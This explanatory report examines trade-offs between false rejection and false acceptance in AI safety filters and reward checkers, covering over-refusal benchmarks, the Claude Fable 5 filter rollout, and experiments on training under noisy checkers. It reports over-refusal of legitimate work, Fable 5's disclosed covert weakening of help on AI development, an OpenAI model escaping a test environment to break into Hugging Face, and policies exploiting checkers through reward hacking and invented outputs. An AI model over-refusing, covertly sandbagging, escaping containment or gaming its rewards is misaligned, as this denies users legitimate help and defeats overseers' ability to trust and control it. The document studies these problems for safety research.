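Catching more harm does not visibly improve precision, but it prevents nine harmful sessions. If even one of those could be catastrophic, preventing them could matter more than everything else in the table.

A second, more careful classifier can review the flags. If it confirms 98% of the flagged harmful sessions and 5% of the flagged harmless ones, about 970 true flags and 5,000 false ones remain. Precision rises to 16%, but the number of missed harmful sessions also rises, from 10 to 30.

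Reviewers can estimate a filter's precision from live traffic by checking a random sample of flagged sessions, but missed harm is much harder to estimate this way. Only about one in a million unflagged sessions is harmful, so a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including one. Developers therefore have to estimate missed harm from test cases they already know to be harmful.

### Precision in live traffic

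In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Its model card has separate sections for offline and online evaluation (OpenAI, 2026). The distinction matters because test sets usually contain a much higher share of abusive images than real uploads do. A hypothetical classifier that caught 90% of abusive images and flagged 0.1% of harmless ones would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set that was half abusive, but only about 8% if 1 in 10,000 uploads were abusive.

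OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI also said that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. This follows from the first estimate, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags gives 1.9 times the precision.

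The improvement for innocent users depends on how precise the old tool was. If 20% of its flags were correct, the new classifier makes 60% fewer false flags. If 40% were correct, the reduction is 80%.

Early partners measured different things, so their results are hard to compare. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at the company fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The fal figure leaves out less confident flags, and the invideo AI figure depends on the company's rules for banning people.

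The classifier was also less reliable at detecting abuse of Black children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that its main signal detected 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It therefore missed 2.5 to 4 times as large a share of the images of Black children. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that publishing such figures helps organisations decide where to set thresholds and when to involve human reviewers.

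False rejections can also affect some groups more than others. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English.

### Benchmarks for over-refusal

The first widely used benchmark for over-refusal was *XSTest*, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023). It has 250 safe prompts of ten kinds, many of which contain a word that sounds dangerous. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. With Meta's recommended instructions, the company's open model Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%.

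*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) made such tests much larger. A language model rewrote harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded risky, and several other models checked the results. The benchmark contains 80,000 of these harmless prompts, including about 1,000 especially hard ones, and 600 harmful prompts. Across the models tested, the rank correlation between refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts was nearly 0.9. Most of the safer models apparently became safer by refusing more of everything, rather than by telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

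These benchmarks are good for finding local dips in the score, but they can't predict how often ordinary users will be refused, because every prompt was chosen to provoke a refusal. *XSTest* is also too small to measure low refusal rates. A model that refused none of its 250 safe prompts could still have a true refusal rate of about 1% on prompts of that kind.

Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* are safety filters trained on examples that a language model generates from a constitution, which is a list of allowed and forbidden content written by developers. An early version resisted attacks well but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an improved version blocked over 95% of attempted attacks in an automated test. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more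 computing power.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced the refusal rate on real traffic to 0.05%. A classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. If 1 in 10,000 requests were harmful and the system caught 99% of them, a 0.05% rate would still mean about five harmless requests flagged for every harmful one.

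A low rate of false flags per request can become a much higher rate per session. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of requests independently, a session with 100 requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one false flag. Long tasks that make hundreds of requests are therefore much more likely to be wrongly flagged than short chats.

### The Claude Fable 5 case

The 2025 classifiers covered a narrow set of weapons-related topics. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used much broader ones that covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's outputs to copy its abilities into another model). When a classifier flagged a request in the company's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic acknowledged that the filters were stricter than ideal and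 said it had accepted this to release the model sooner.

The average does not reflect biologists' experience, because most biology and chemistry requests triggered the fallback. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that users complained that harmless requests set off the filters and that sessions stopped mid-task.

Anthropic disclosed in the model's documentation that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with some advanced AI development without telling the user, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) recounts in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers objected within hours. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. A spokesperson said the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and that users might see more false positives while it refined the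 classifiers.

The August update, which cut biology fallbacks by 85%, took several weeks. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and used the result to develop new training data. Far more questions about symptoms, lab results and basic biology now reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which was Opus 5 at the time of the update.

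Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. It says nothing else about missed harm and gives no miss rate for either version. A classifier can produce 85% fewer fallbacks by distinguishing requests better, by raising its threshold, or both, and raising the threshold alone would let more harmful requests through. The company says its classifier did get better at distinguishing requests, but without a miss rate outsiders can't tell how much the update reduced protection, if at all.

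In August, Anthropic described the 85% as the drop in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* described it as the drop in how often the filters fire on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If 900 of every 1,000 biology fallbacks were harmless elementary questions and the other 100 were dual-use research, an 85% drop in the harmless ones alone would cut the total by only 77%.

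With the September release, Fable 5.1, the cybersecurity filters intervened about 60% less per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of the drop came from a policy change, because Anthropic began to allow searches for software vulnerabilities, though not the development of exploits. The 60% therefore doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became. Anthropic says in the system card that it chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the new model is more capable, and that the filters are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

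### How the filters distorted benchmark scores

Independent testers had to decide how to score a question that Fable 5 was not allowed to answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI published scores under two rules.

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers the refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |
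| Overall Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |

If both GPQA scores come from the same run, the filters blocked at least 38% of the questions, because Opus 4.8 then answered that share correctly. These are exam questions, so nearly all of those blocks were presumably mistakes. The overall index fell by only 0.22 points, so anyone who looked only at the average would have missed the problem.

The rate of intervention varied with the subject of the test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in one general index. It also reports refusals on 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many disciplines, and on about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, which tests long tasks. Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These results are consistent with the company's figure of under 5% of sessions, because ordinary users ask about other things.

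Finding the affected answers took effort because Claude Code recorded each model switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. A tester who read only the answers could mistake Opus 4.8's work for Fable 5's.

Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 give a cleaner estimate of how much the filters reduce performance. Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards, scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, compared with 55.8% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with its filters on and says they probably lowered its scores. Tasks that triggered the filters scored zero on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but on most other tests an Opus model completed them.

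### Scope and threshold

A classifier has a *scope*, which is what it is supposed to catch, as well as a threshold. Confusing the two makes published error rates misleading. Anthropic defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". If the scope includes virology, blocking a vaccine researcher's question doesn't count as a false positive, even though the research is legitimate. It is a false rejection if we judge it by whether the question deserved an answer.

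A developer could therefore report fewer false positives by widening the scope of what a filter is meant to block. Suppose it blocks 100 legitimate requests, 60 of which are dual-use research within that scope. The official false positive count is 40. If the developer widens the scope to cover 30 of those 40, the count drops to 10, but the filter still blocks all 100. A useful report would list blocked legitimate requests inside the scope separately from those outside it.

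Developers can quickly change the scope of some classifiers, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, by editing a written policy instead of retraining the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* notes that OpenAI often launches models under stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns how people use the models. It also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard on complex risks.

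### Rerouting, notice and appeal

If a filter reroutes flagged requests to a weaker model, a user whose legitimate request is flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though possibly a worse one. The GPQA scores show how much this can help, because Opus 4.8 correctly answered questions that would otherwise have counted as failures. Rerouting helps least when the task needs the stronger model, as advanced biology research may. The fallback model must also be weak enough, or have strong enough safeguards of its own, for the developer to accept the risk that it will answer a harmful request.

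A wrongly flagged request can affect the rest of a conversation. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, explains that after a flagged request causes a switch to a weaker model, that model stays selected. The user can switch back, but the original request may trigger the filter again if it remains in the conversation. The filter also checks files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. Benchmarks made of single prompts don't measure either problem.

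Programmers who use the model through its API get no automatic fallback unless they configure one. Without a fallback, a refusal could stop a long automated task partway through, so they should test how their application behaves after a refusal.

Telling users when a filter blocks a request lets them rephrase, use another model or complain. It also helps the developer, because users can't report false rejections they don't know about. Anthropic labels each rerouted answer with the model that wrote it and has a feedback button for wrong blocks. Complaints alone can't measure the false rejection rate, since many people won't report a block. Developers can also audit a random sample of flags, but this requires storing conversations. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required all traffic to be stored for 30 days, partly to identify false positives, and some testers withheld their private questions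 as a result.

If a provider charges for blocked requests, users also pay for legitimate requests that a filter blocks by mistake. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI development classifiers block before any output, and says that charging for them disrupts coordinated attacks. It doesn't charge for such blocks in other categories, and says that the three categories it charges for had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026.

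### Verified access

A harmful request and a harmless one can be worded identically. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. No amount of training will let a classifier that reads only the text tell a vaccine developer from somebody who wants the pathogen for a weapon, but information about the user can distinguish them.

Vetting users also increases the share of flags that are false. Suppose it reduces the share of harmful sessions from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. A classifier that still flags 1% of harmless sessions would then make about 10,000 false flags for every true one, so there is a strong case for relaxing it. The remaining risk is that someone who steals or misuses a vetted account would face fewer safeguards.

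Anthropic runs one such programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. When Mythos 5.1 launched, only a set of US organisations had access, though Anthropic said it was working with the US government to include more in the US and abroad. Anthropic's later *Claude Mythos 5.2* page still describes access for "a set of vetted organizations", with separate applications for researchers and security teams. Small laboratories, students and many researchers abroad get the same restrictions as anonymous users until they are admitted to a programme.

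### The dispute over strictness

If one missed request could contribute to a biological weapon, preventing that might justify a strict filter that interrupts many sessions. Anthropic says Fable 5 can outperform experts on some complex biology tasks and could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable elsewhere. The company adds that the alternative to a broad filter was to delay the whole model by weeks or months, which would have affected every user.

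Persistent attackers strengthen this case. A filter that catches 99% of harmful attempts has a 63% chance of missing at least one of 100 independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated flags can expose an attacker's account. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every general method of bypassing its filters, and aims to make any remaining methods slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

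Critics reply that strict filters hinder defenders more than attackers. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) describes how, in July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate. Switching to GLM-5.2, which the company could run itself, delayed its response. Bianco, who writes for the security group Cisco Talos, argues that most organisations lack the expertise to make such a switch during an emergency.

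Medical researchers face a similar loss. Goldman reports that Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the launch restrictions would hinder AI work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research and drug development on its help page. This evidence shows that the filters obstruct legitimate work, but not how much research they have delayed or prevented.

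Much of the disagreement is about what attackers can obtain elsewhere. Bianco argues that freely available models with few restrictions have closed most of the gap in reasoning, so a filter on a leading model denies attackers little. Anthropic's argument depends on its model offering attackers something they can't get elsewhere. Both could be right, since Bianco is writing about cybersecurity and Anthropic's strongest claim concerns biology. A filter could then be too strict for cybersecurity but justified for biology, which is a reason to set and test the filters for each field separately.

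Bianco recommends that security teams monitor how often models refuse their work and keep a substitute ready. A hospital or laboratory could also check for refusals by running a sample of its past tasks through a model before relying on it, and again whenever the developer changes the filter.

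## Weighing false rejection against exploitation

Making a checker or filter more lenient reduces false rejections but usually adds false acceptances, which a policy may learn to exploit. The harm from either error depends more on whether the policy can learn to trigger or avoid it than on how often it occurs. Random errors are the simplest case because the policy can't learn to do either.

### Random errors and Youden's index

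Youden's index is J = 1 − f − a, where f is the false rejection rate and a is the false acceptance rate. In January 2026, Rad and colleagues worked out how J affects training with GRPO, which compares a group of answers to the same problem.

Suppose a share w of the policy's answers to a problem are wrong. The checker accepts a correct answer with probability 1 − f and a wrong one with probability a, so the average reward is

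q = (1 − w)(1 − f) + wa = 1 − f − Jw

GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which is σ = √(q(1 − q)) when every reward is 0 or 1. A correct answer then has an average advantage of (1 − f − q)/σ, and a wrong one has (a − q)/σ. The gap between them is

(1 − f − a)/σ = J/σ

With a learning rate of η, the share of wrong answers changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

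Every factor on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is above 0, the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and wrong answers become rarer. If J is 0, it accepts both equally often, and training favours neither. If J is below 0, wrong answers earn more reward on average and eventually replace correct ones.

### Why false rejections slow the end of training

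In this model, any checker with J above 0 eventually eliminates wrong answers. False rejections make the last stage much slower because they keep the standard deviation high.

If the checker never rejects a correct answer, nearly every reward is 1 once wrong answers are rare. The standard deviation of the rewards then shrinks to about √(Jw), and dividing by this small number magnifies the penalty for each wrong answer the checker catches. The equation becomes roughly dw/dt = −η√J · w^1.5, so the share of wrong answers, w, falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time.

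A checker that rejects some correct answers keeps doing so however good the policy becomes. The standard deviation therefore stays near √(f(1 − f)), the equation becomes roughly dw/dt = −(ηJ/σ) · w², and the share of wrong answers falls only in proportion to 1/t. Training must then run about 100 times as long to cut that share to a hundredth, compared with 10 times as long without false rejections. Any false rejection rate above zero eventually has this effect, but a low rate matters only once wrong answers are about as rare as false rejections.

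Many training runs also penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that the share of wrong answers then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A weaker reward signal leaves more wrong answers at that point, so random errors in the reward can lower the final accuracy as well as slow training.

### A test with equal J

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They flipped the verdicts of the unit tests at random and averaged five runs for each setting. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

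| J | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of learning. At J = 0.3, false rejections did less damage than false acceptances. Rad and colleagues' theory about the last stage of training predicts the reverse, with the checker that makes no false rejections finishing ahead, although they say the result supports the theory. The runs never reached that stage, because they stopped after 1,410 steps with about four-fifths of the problems unsolved.

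The formula for the advantage gap explains the result better. On a problem that the policy solves 13% of the time, σ is 0.19 for the checker that wrongly rejects and 0.44 for the one that wrongly accepts. The gaps are therefore about 1.6 and 0.7 with very large groups, and about 0.75 and 0.60 with the groups of eight used in the test. The checker that wrongly rejects has the larger gap in both cases, but the order reverses once the policy solves a problem more than half the time. False rejections remove much of the training signal from hard problems, but false acceptances with the same J remove more.

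J does not predict the outcome for every model. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that reversed the rewards for a random share of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a benchmark when 40% of the questions had reversed rewards, compared with 75.9% when none did. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although J was 0.4.

### Systematic errors

Real checkers tend to repeat the same mistakes, which gives a policy a pattern to learn. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where an exact checker could measure the policy's true success throughout. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with a variant of GRPO. With an exact checker, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%. The researchers then added one type of error at a time to the checker.

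| Error added to the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers at random | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX formula marker | Delay |
| Rejects every correct answer written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right number | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse |

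A policy delayed by false rejections eventually did about as well as one trained with an exact checker. Gupta and Joshi note one exception, in which OLMo finished lower after the checker rejected 50% of correct answers at random. They report that the study's final scores were 85.6% with an exact checker, 64.3% when the checker accepted "Certainly", and 0.6% when it accepted "python".

False rejection was most extreme in the English case, where the checker at first rejected nearly every correct answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models then learned the arithmetic.

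The two keywords led to different results because the "Certainly" policy learned to put the word at the start of mostly sound reasoning, while the "python" policy learned to write code it could not run and invent the output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a *conditional advantage*, the average true advantage of the answers that contain a trigger. Suppose 20% of all answers are correct, which gives a correct answer a true advantage of 2 and a wrong one −0.5. If 30% of the answers with the trigger are correct, the conditional advantage is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.25. If only 10% are correct, it is −0.25.

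They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Phrases that were common at the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative, and mostly to a plateau if it was positive. Phrases that were rare at the start could also cause a plateau if their conditional advantage was positive, by spreading along with correct answers. If it was negative, they died out before the policy could exploit them.

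### Why a policy learns around one error and into the other

A policy moves towards whatever earns more reward. If a checker rejects correct answers in one format but accepts them in another, the policy switches formats and the false rejections stop. But if a checker accepts wrong answers that contain a keyword, the policy uses the keyword more often and the false acceptances multiply.

J can therefore mislead developers who measure it only before training. In the English case, J started near 0 and rose as the policy found answers that the checker accepted. With an exploitable keyword, J can start near 1 and fall to 0 once every answer contains the keyword. All answers then earn the same reward, so the policy can learn nothing more from the checker.

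A policy can learn to work around a false rejection only if the checker accepts some other answer. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects every answer in some domain, the policy gets no useful signal there.

The recovery in the English case also looks more complete than it was, because the researchers measured only whether the sums were correct. A user who wanted an answer in English would not consider a correct answer in Chinese a full recovery. Systematic false rejections may remove behaviour that people value without reducing accuracy.

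False acceptances can do more harm even when there are fewer of them. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right number. Egashira and colleagues then made it accept errors on only one side, which roughly halved the range of accepted wrong answers. The policies did worse, especially OLMo, probably because the one-sided reward pushed them to overshoot or undershoot consistently.

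Using an exact checker at every tenth training step helped: learning was mostly delayed where it would otherwise have plateaued. Preventing the collapse required one at every second step. In most cases the policy still learned the trigger, but combined it with correct reasoning.

### What happens when the two error rates swap

The test of equal J by Rad and colleagues suggests that false rejections are the safer error, at least early in training. Larger experiments by Plesner and colleagues seem to test this further, because they varied the two error rates separately. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with 25 combinations of false rejection and false acceptance rates, each from 5% to 50%. The table shows the best average share of unit tests passed for four pairs of combinations in which the two rates are swapped. Without errors, the best average share was 0.900.

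| The two error rates | Higher rate for rejections | Higher rate for acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 40% | 0.891 | 0.887 |
| 5% and 50% | 0.896 | 0.878 |
| 15% and 50% | 0.860 | 0.886 |
| 30% and 50% | 0.888 | 0.864 |

False rejections look safer in three rows and false acceptances in the other. Plesner and colleagues warn that the results do not show that either error is generally preferable. Each combination had essentially one training run, and the design could not separate the effects of the two errors.

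The errors in this experiment applied to whole groups of answers. A false rejection turned every passed test in the group into a failure, and a false acceptance turned every failed test into a pass. Either one alone gave all the answers the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from the group. Both together reversed the rewards. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the chance that a group's rewards are all the same or reversed, although a penalty for bad formatting complicates this slightly. The differences in the table are therefore probably noise.

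Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. Two such judges, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, both recognised over 90% of the passes in their own policy's programs, but a larger share of the small judge's predicted passes were wrong. The policy trained with the small judge peaked at 0.704, compared with 0.871 for the large judge, and then got worse while the small judge's reward kept rising. This pattern suggests exploitation, although each judge had only one run. The small judge was not a good reward even though it recognised most passes.

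### Leaky tests and one-sided checkers

A policy doesn't always exploit a checker that accepts wrong answers. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared two sets of tests for the same 250 Python problems. The original set, with about three tests per problem, let many wrong programs through. The stricter set had about 105 per problem. Zhang preregistered the analysis, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each set, for 400 steps.

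The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the policies trained with them did only 0.20 points worse on new problems, with an upper limit of 0.75 points at 95% confidence. The rate of false acceptances stayed level during training, and untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. In the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick to learn, though larger models or models trained for longer could still find one.

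Zhang also inspected all 2,821 programs that the original tests rewarded and the stricter tests rejected. Only 48% were verifiably wrong. The stricter tests probably rejected many of the others falsely, so a developer who counted every disagreement as a wrong program would overestimate how often the original tests reward wrong programs.

In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) call a checker one-sided if it is unreliable only when it accepts. For example, a program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still have a bug. Xu and colleagues measured three types of checker on answers from Qwen3-4B.

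| Checker | Rejected answers that were correct | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests for programming problems (CodeContests) | 0% | 21% | 9% |
| Rule checks for logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 0% | 73% | 65% |
| The model looking for errors in its own mathematics (OlympiadBench) | 4% | 46% | 88% |

The NOPO method makes rejected answers less likely and doesn't directly reinforce accepted ones. It scales each adjustment by the share of answers in the group that the checker accepted, so a group has no effect if the checker rejects every answer in it.

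NOPO raised the average chance that at least one of 16 answers was correct from 46.9% to 52.9%, while GRPO reached 48.9%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, NOPO reached 52.1% and GRPO 48.3%. This measure may favour NOPO because varied answers score better on it, and training on accepted answers tends to reduce variety. A developer who needs one good answer would also need to compare success on a single attempt.

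Conversely, the same reasoning suggests that when a mathematics checker rarely accepts wrong answers but often rejects correct ones, its acceptances deserve more weight than its rejections.

### Pessimism in preference reward models

Developers can also apply pessimism to reward models trained on human comparisons, by lowering the scores of answers unlike those in the training data.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, proposed a method called PET, which repeatedly trains a reward model against its own favourite answers:

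1. A language model writes 64 answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.
2. Training lowers that answer's score relative to the score of an ordinary answer.
3. Training also penalises the reward model for disagreeing with the human comparisons, which limits how far it can lower scores that the data support.

The PET experiments used models with 1 billion parameters to summarize online posts. The table shows how often a larger language model preferred the policy's summary to one written by a person. The usual protection against exploitation is a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

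| Reward model | Without the usual penalty | With the usual penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.2% | 40.2% |
| PET | 40.8% | 36.0% |

Either precaution alone prevented the collapse, with about equal results. Using both lowered performance by between four and five points. Xu and colleagues attribute this to excess pessimism, because the usual penalty also rules out good policies that differ a lot from the starting model. Developers who add PET may therefore get better results by weakening or removing the usual penalty.

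Another approach trains several reward models and uses the lowest of their scores. Suppose five models score three answers as follows:

| Answer | Scores | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and good | 0.7 from all five | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Unusual and better | 0.9 from four, 0.4 from one | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Unusual and bad | 0.9 from four, 0.1 from one | 0.74 | 0.10 |

Averaging the models' scores ranks the bad answer above the familiar one. Taking the minimum avoids this mistake, but it also ranks the best answer below the familiar one, because a low score from one model is enough to reject an answer, whether or not that score is right.

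The protection depends on the models making different mistakes, because if all five overrate the same trick, the minimum overrates it too. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses such a minimum and treats each model as an independent estimate of the true reward. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews evidence that combining scores conservatively can substantially reduce exploitation, especially when the human labels contain errors. It also warns that training models from different random starting points doesn't guarantee different errors. Ensembles work better when the models differ from the start of pretraining than when they differ only in the final stage of training.

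Pessimism can also help in best-of-N sampling, where a system keeps the highest-scoring of N answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. They subtract a multiple of the network's error from the reward, which penalises unusual answers because the error is larger on them.

They tested this with 512 answers per problem from a 3-billion-parameter model. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen answers. The network had trained only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

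| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning tasks | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

With the reward model alone, GSM8K accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell as the number of answers per problem grew, because the system had more chances to pick an overrated one. The penalty prevented most of that fall. It also corrected some underestimates, in one example moving a short, correct answer from 976th out of 1,000 to first place.

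Most of the gain came from choosing typical answers, since the penalty worked almost as well without the reward model on GSM8K and better without it on the other two tests. Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method for penalising all unusual answers equally, which prevents it from choosing better answers that are slightly unusual. Their own penalty can have a milder form of this fault, because it measures how unfamiliar an answer is, not whether it is wrong. These benchmarks are unlikely to reveal this fault, because most of the problems have conventional solutions. Creative writing or research tasks would test the penalty harder.

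*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on fixed data led to more reward hacking when reasoning models later trained on their own new answers. The later training used the average score of several reward models, and the policy quickly found answers that some of them scored too high. The paper recommends balancing the quality of the first stage against the damage in the second, a trade-off similar to setting the strength of CQL's penalty.

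### A decision rule

J treats the two errors as equally important, and the policy can change both rates during training. A better way to compare checkers is to multiply the cost of each error by how often it will occur:

expected cost per output = g · f · C_R + (1 − g) · a\* · C_A

Here g is the share of outputs that are good, C_R is the loss from rejecting a good output, and C_A is the loss from accepting a bad one. a\* is the false acceptance rate after the policy has had time to exploit the checker.

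Suppose a strict checker rejects 40% of good outputs and accepts 1% of bad ones, while a lenient checker rejects 5% of good outputs and accepts 30% of bad ones. The strict checker's error rates are close to those of the reward model AceMath-7B-RM. The last row of the table assumes that half of the outputs are good and that each error counts as a loss of 1.

| | Strict | Lenient | Lenient, after the policy learns a loophole |
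|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs rejected | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Bad outputs accepted | 1% | 30% | 100% |
| J | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| Expected cost per output | 0.205 | 0.175 | 0.525 |

Before training, the lenient checker is better on both measures. If the policy learns a loophole that makes every bad output pass, J falls below zero and the expected cost triples. The actual cost would probably be even higher, because the policy would also produce fewer good outputs.

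With these weights on the two errors, the lenient checker is better only while it accepts less than 36% of bad outputs, which leaves little room above the initial 30%. If the policy either learns the full loophole or doesn't exploit the checker at all, a 9% chance that it learns the loophole is enough to make the strict checker better. If the policy is certain to learn it, the lenient checker is worth using only when rejecting a good output is at least 2.8 times as bad as accepting a bad one.

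Egashira and colleagues found that a policy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first, so the strict checker's low initial rate of false acceptance does not make it safe. If the policy learned to exploit a full loophole in the strict checker, J would fall to −0.4. Developers therefore need to know whether the wrong answers it accepts share a pattern that the policy can learn.

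The false rejection rate can change too. If all of the strict checker's false rejections concern formatting, the policy may learn to avoid them, in which case they mainly add training time. If the checker rejects every good answer of some important kind, the policy may stop giving such answers altogether. A developer should weigh these two cases very differently, even when the measured rates are the same.

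### Estimating the acceptance rate after optimisation

Developers can't measure a\* with a fixed test set, because it depends on how hard the policy searches for errors. Rajan asked language models to find wrong code changes that would pass the tests for 49 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 58% on average. These figures count tasks with at least one accepted error, so they are not false acceptance rates, but they show how much a checker's apparent safety depends on the attacker.

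Language model judges also differ in how easily they are fooled. Gupta and Joshi report that, on average, Llama-3-70B accepted responses containing only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 81% of the time, while GPT-4o accepted them 15% of the time. In another study, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

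A short training run with an audit of accepted outputs gives more direct evidence. The developer should count errors, look for repeated phrases, formats and types of mistake, and repeat the audit after adding a second checker such as TinyV.

### When leniency is the better choice

The rule favours leniency when nothing optimises against the checker. If a developer uses a classifier once to remove bad examples from an existing dataset, the classifier's false acceptance rate should stay close to the measured one, because the people who wrote those examples never saw its scores. Picking the best of a few answers also puts little pressure on the checker, although the pressure grows with the number of answers. A public safety filter does come under pressure, even if it never changes, because attackers can search for its weaknesses.

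Leniency also makes sense when rejecting a good output has serious consequences. If a research system produces one correct proof in 1,000 attempts, a checker that rejects it may waste the whole search, while a person can dismiss a few wrong proofs. The choice is harder for the Fable 5 filters because both errors can have serious consequences.

False acceptance does less harm when the mistake can be reversed. A robot arm in a simulator can try a doubtful lift and start again if it drops the object, whereas a dropped object in a hospital may injure someone. A programming system can accept a doubtful change into a test version and remove it later. Reversibility helps only if someone detects the mistake before the policy learns from it or other work depends on it. A developer can have a stricter checker review a random sample of what a lenient first checker accepts, and tighten the first checker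 when the sample shows a pattern of mistakes.
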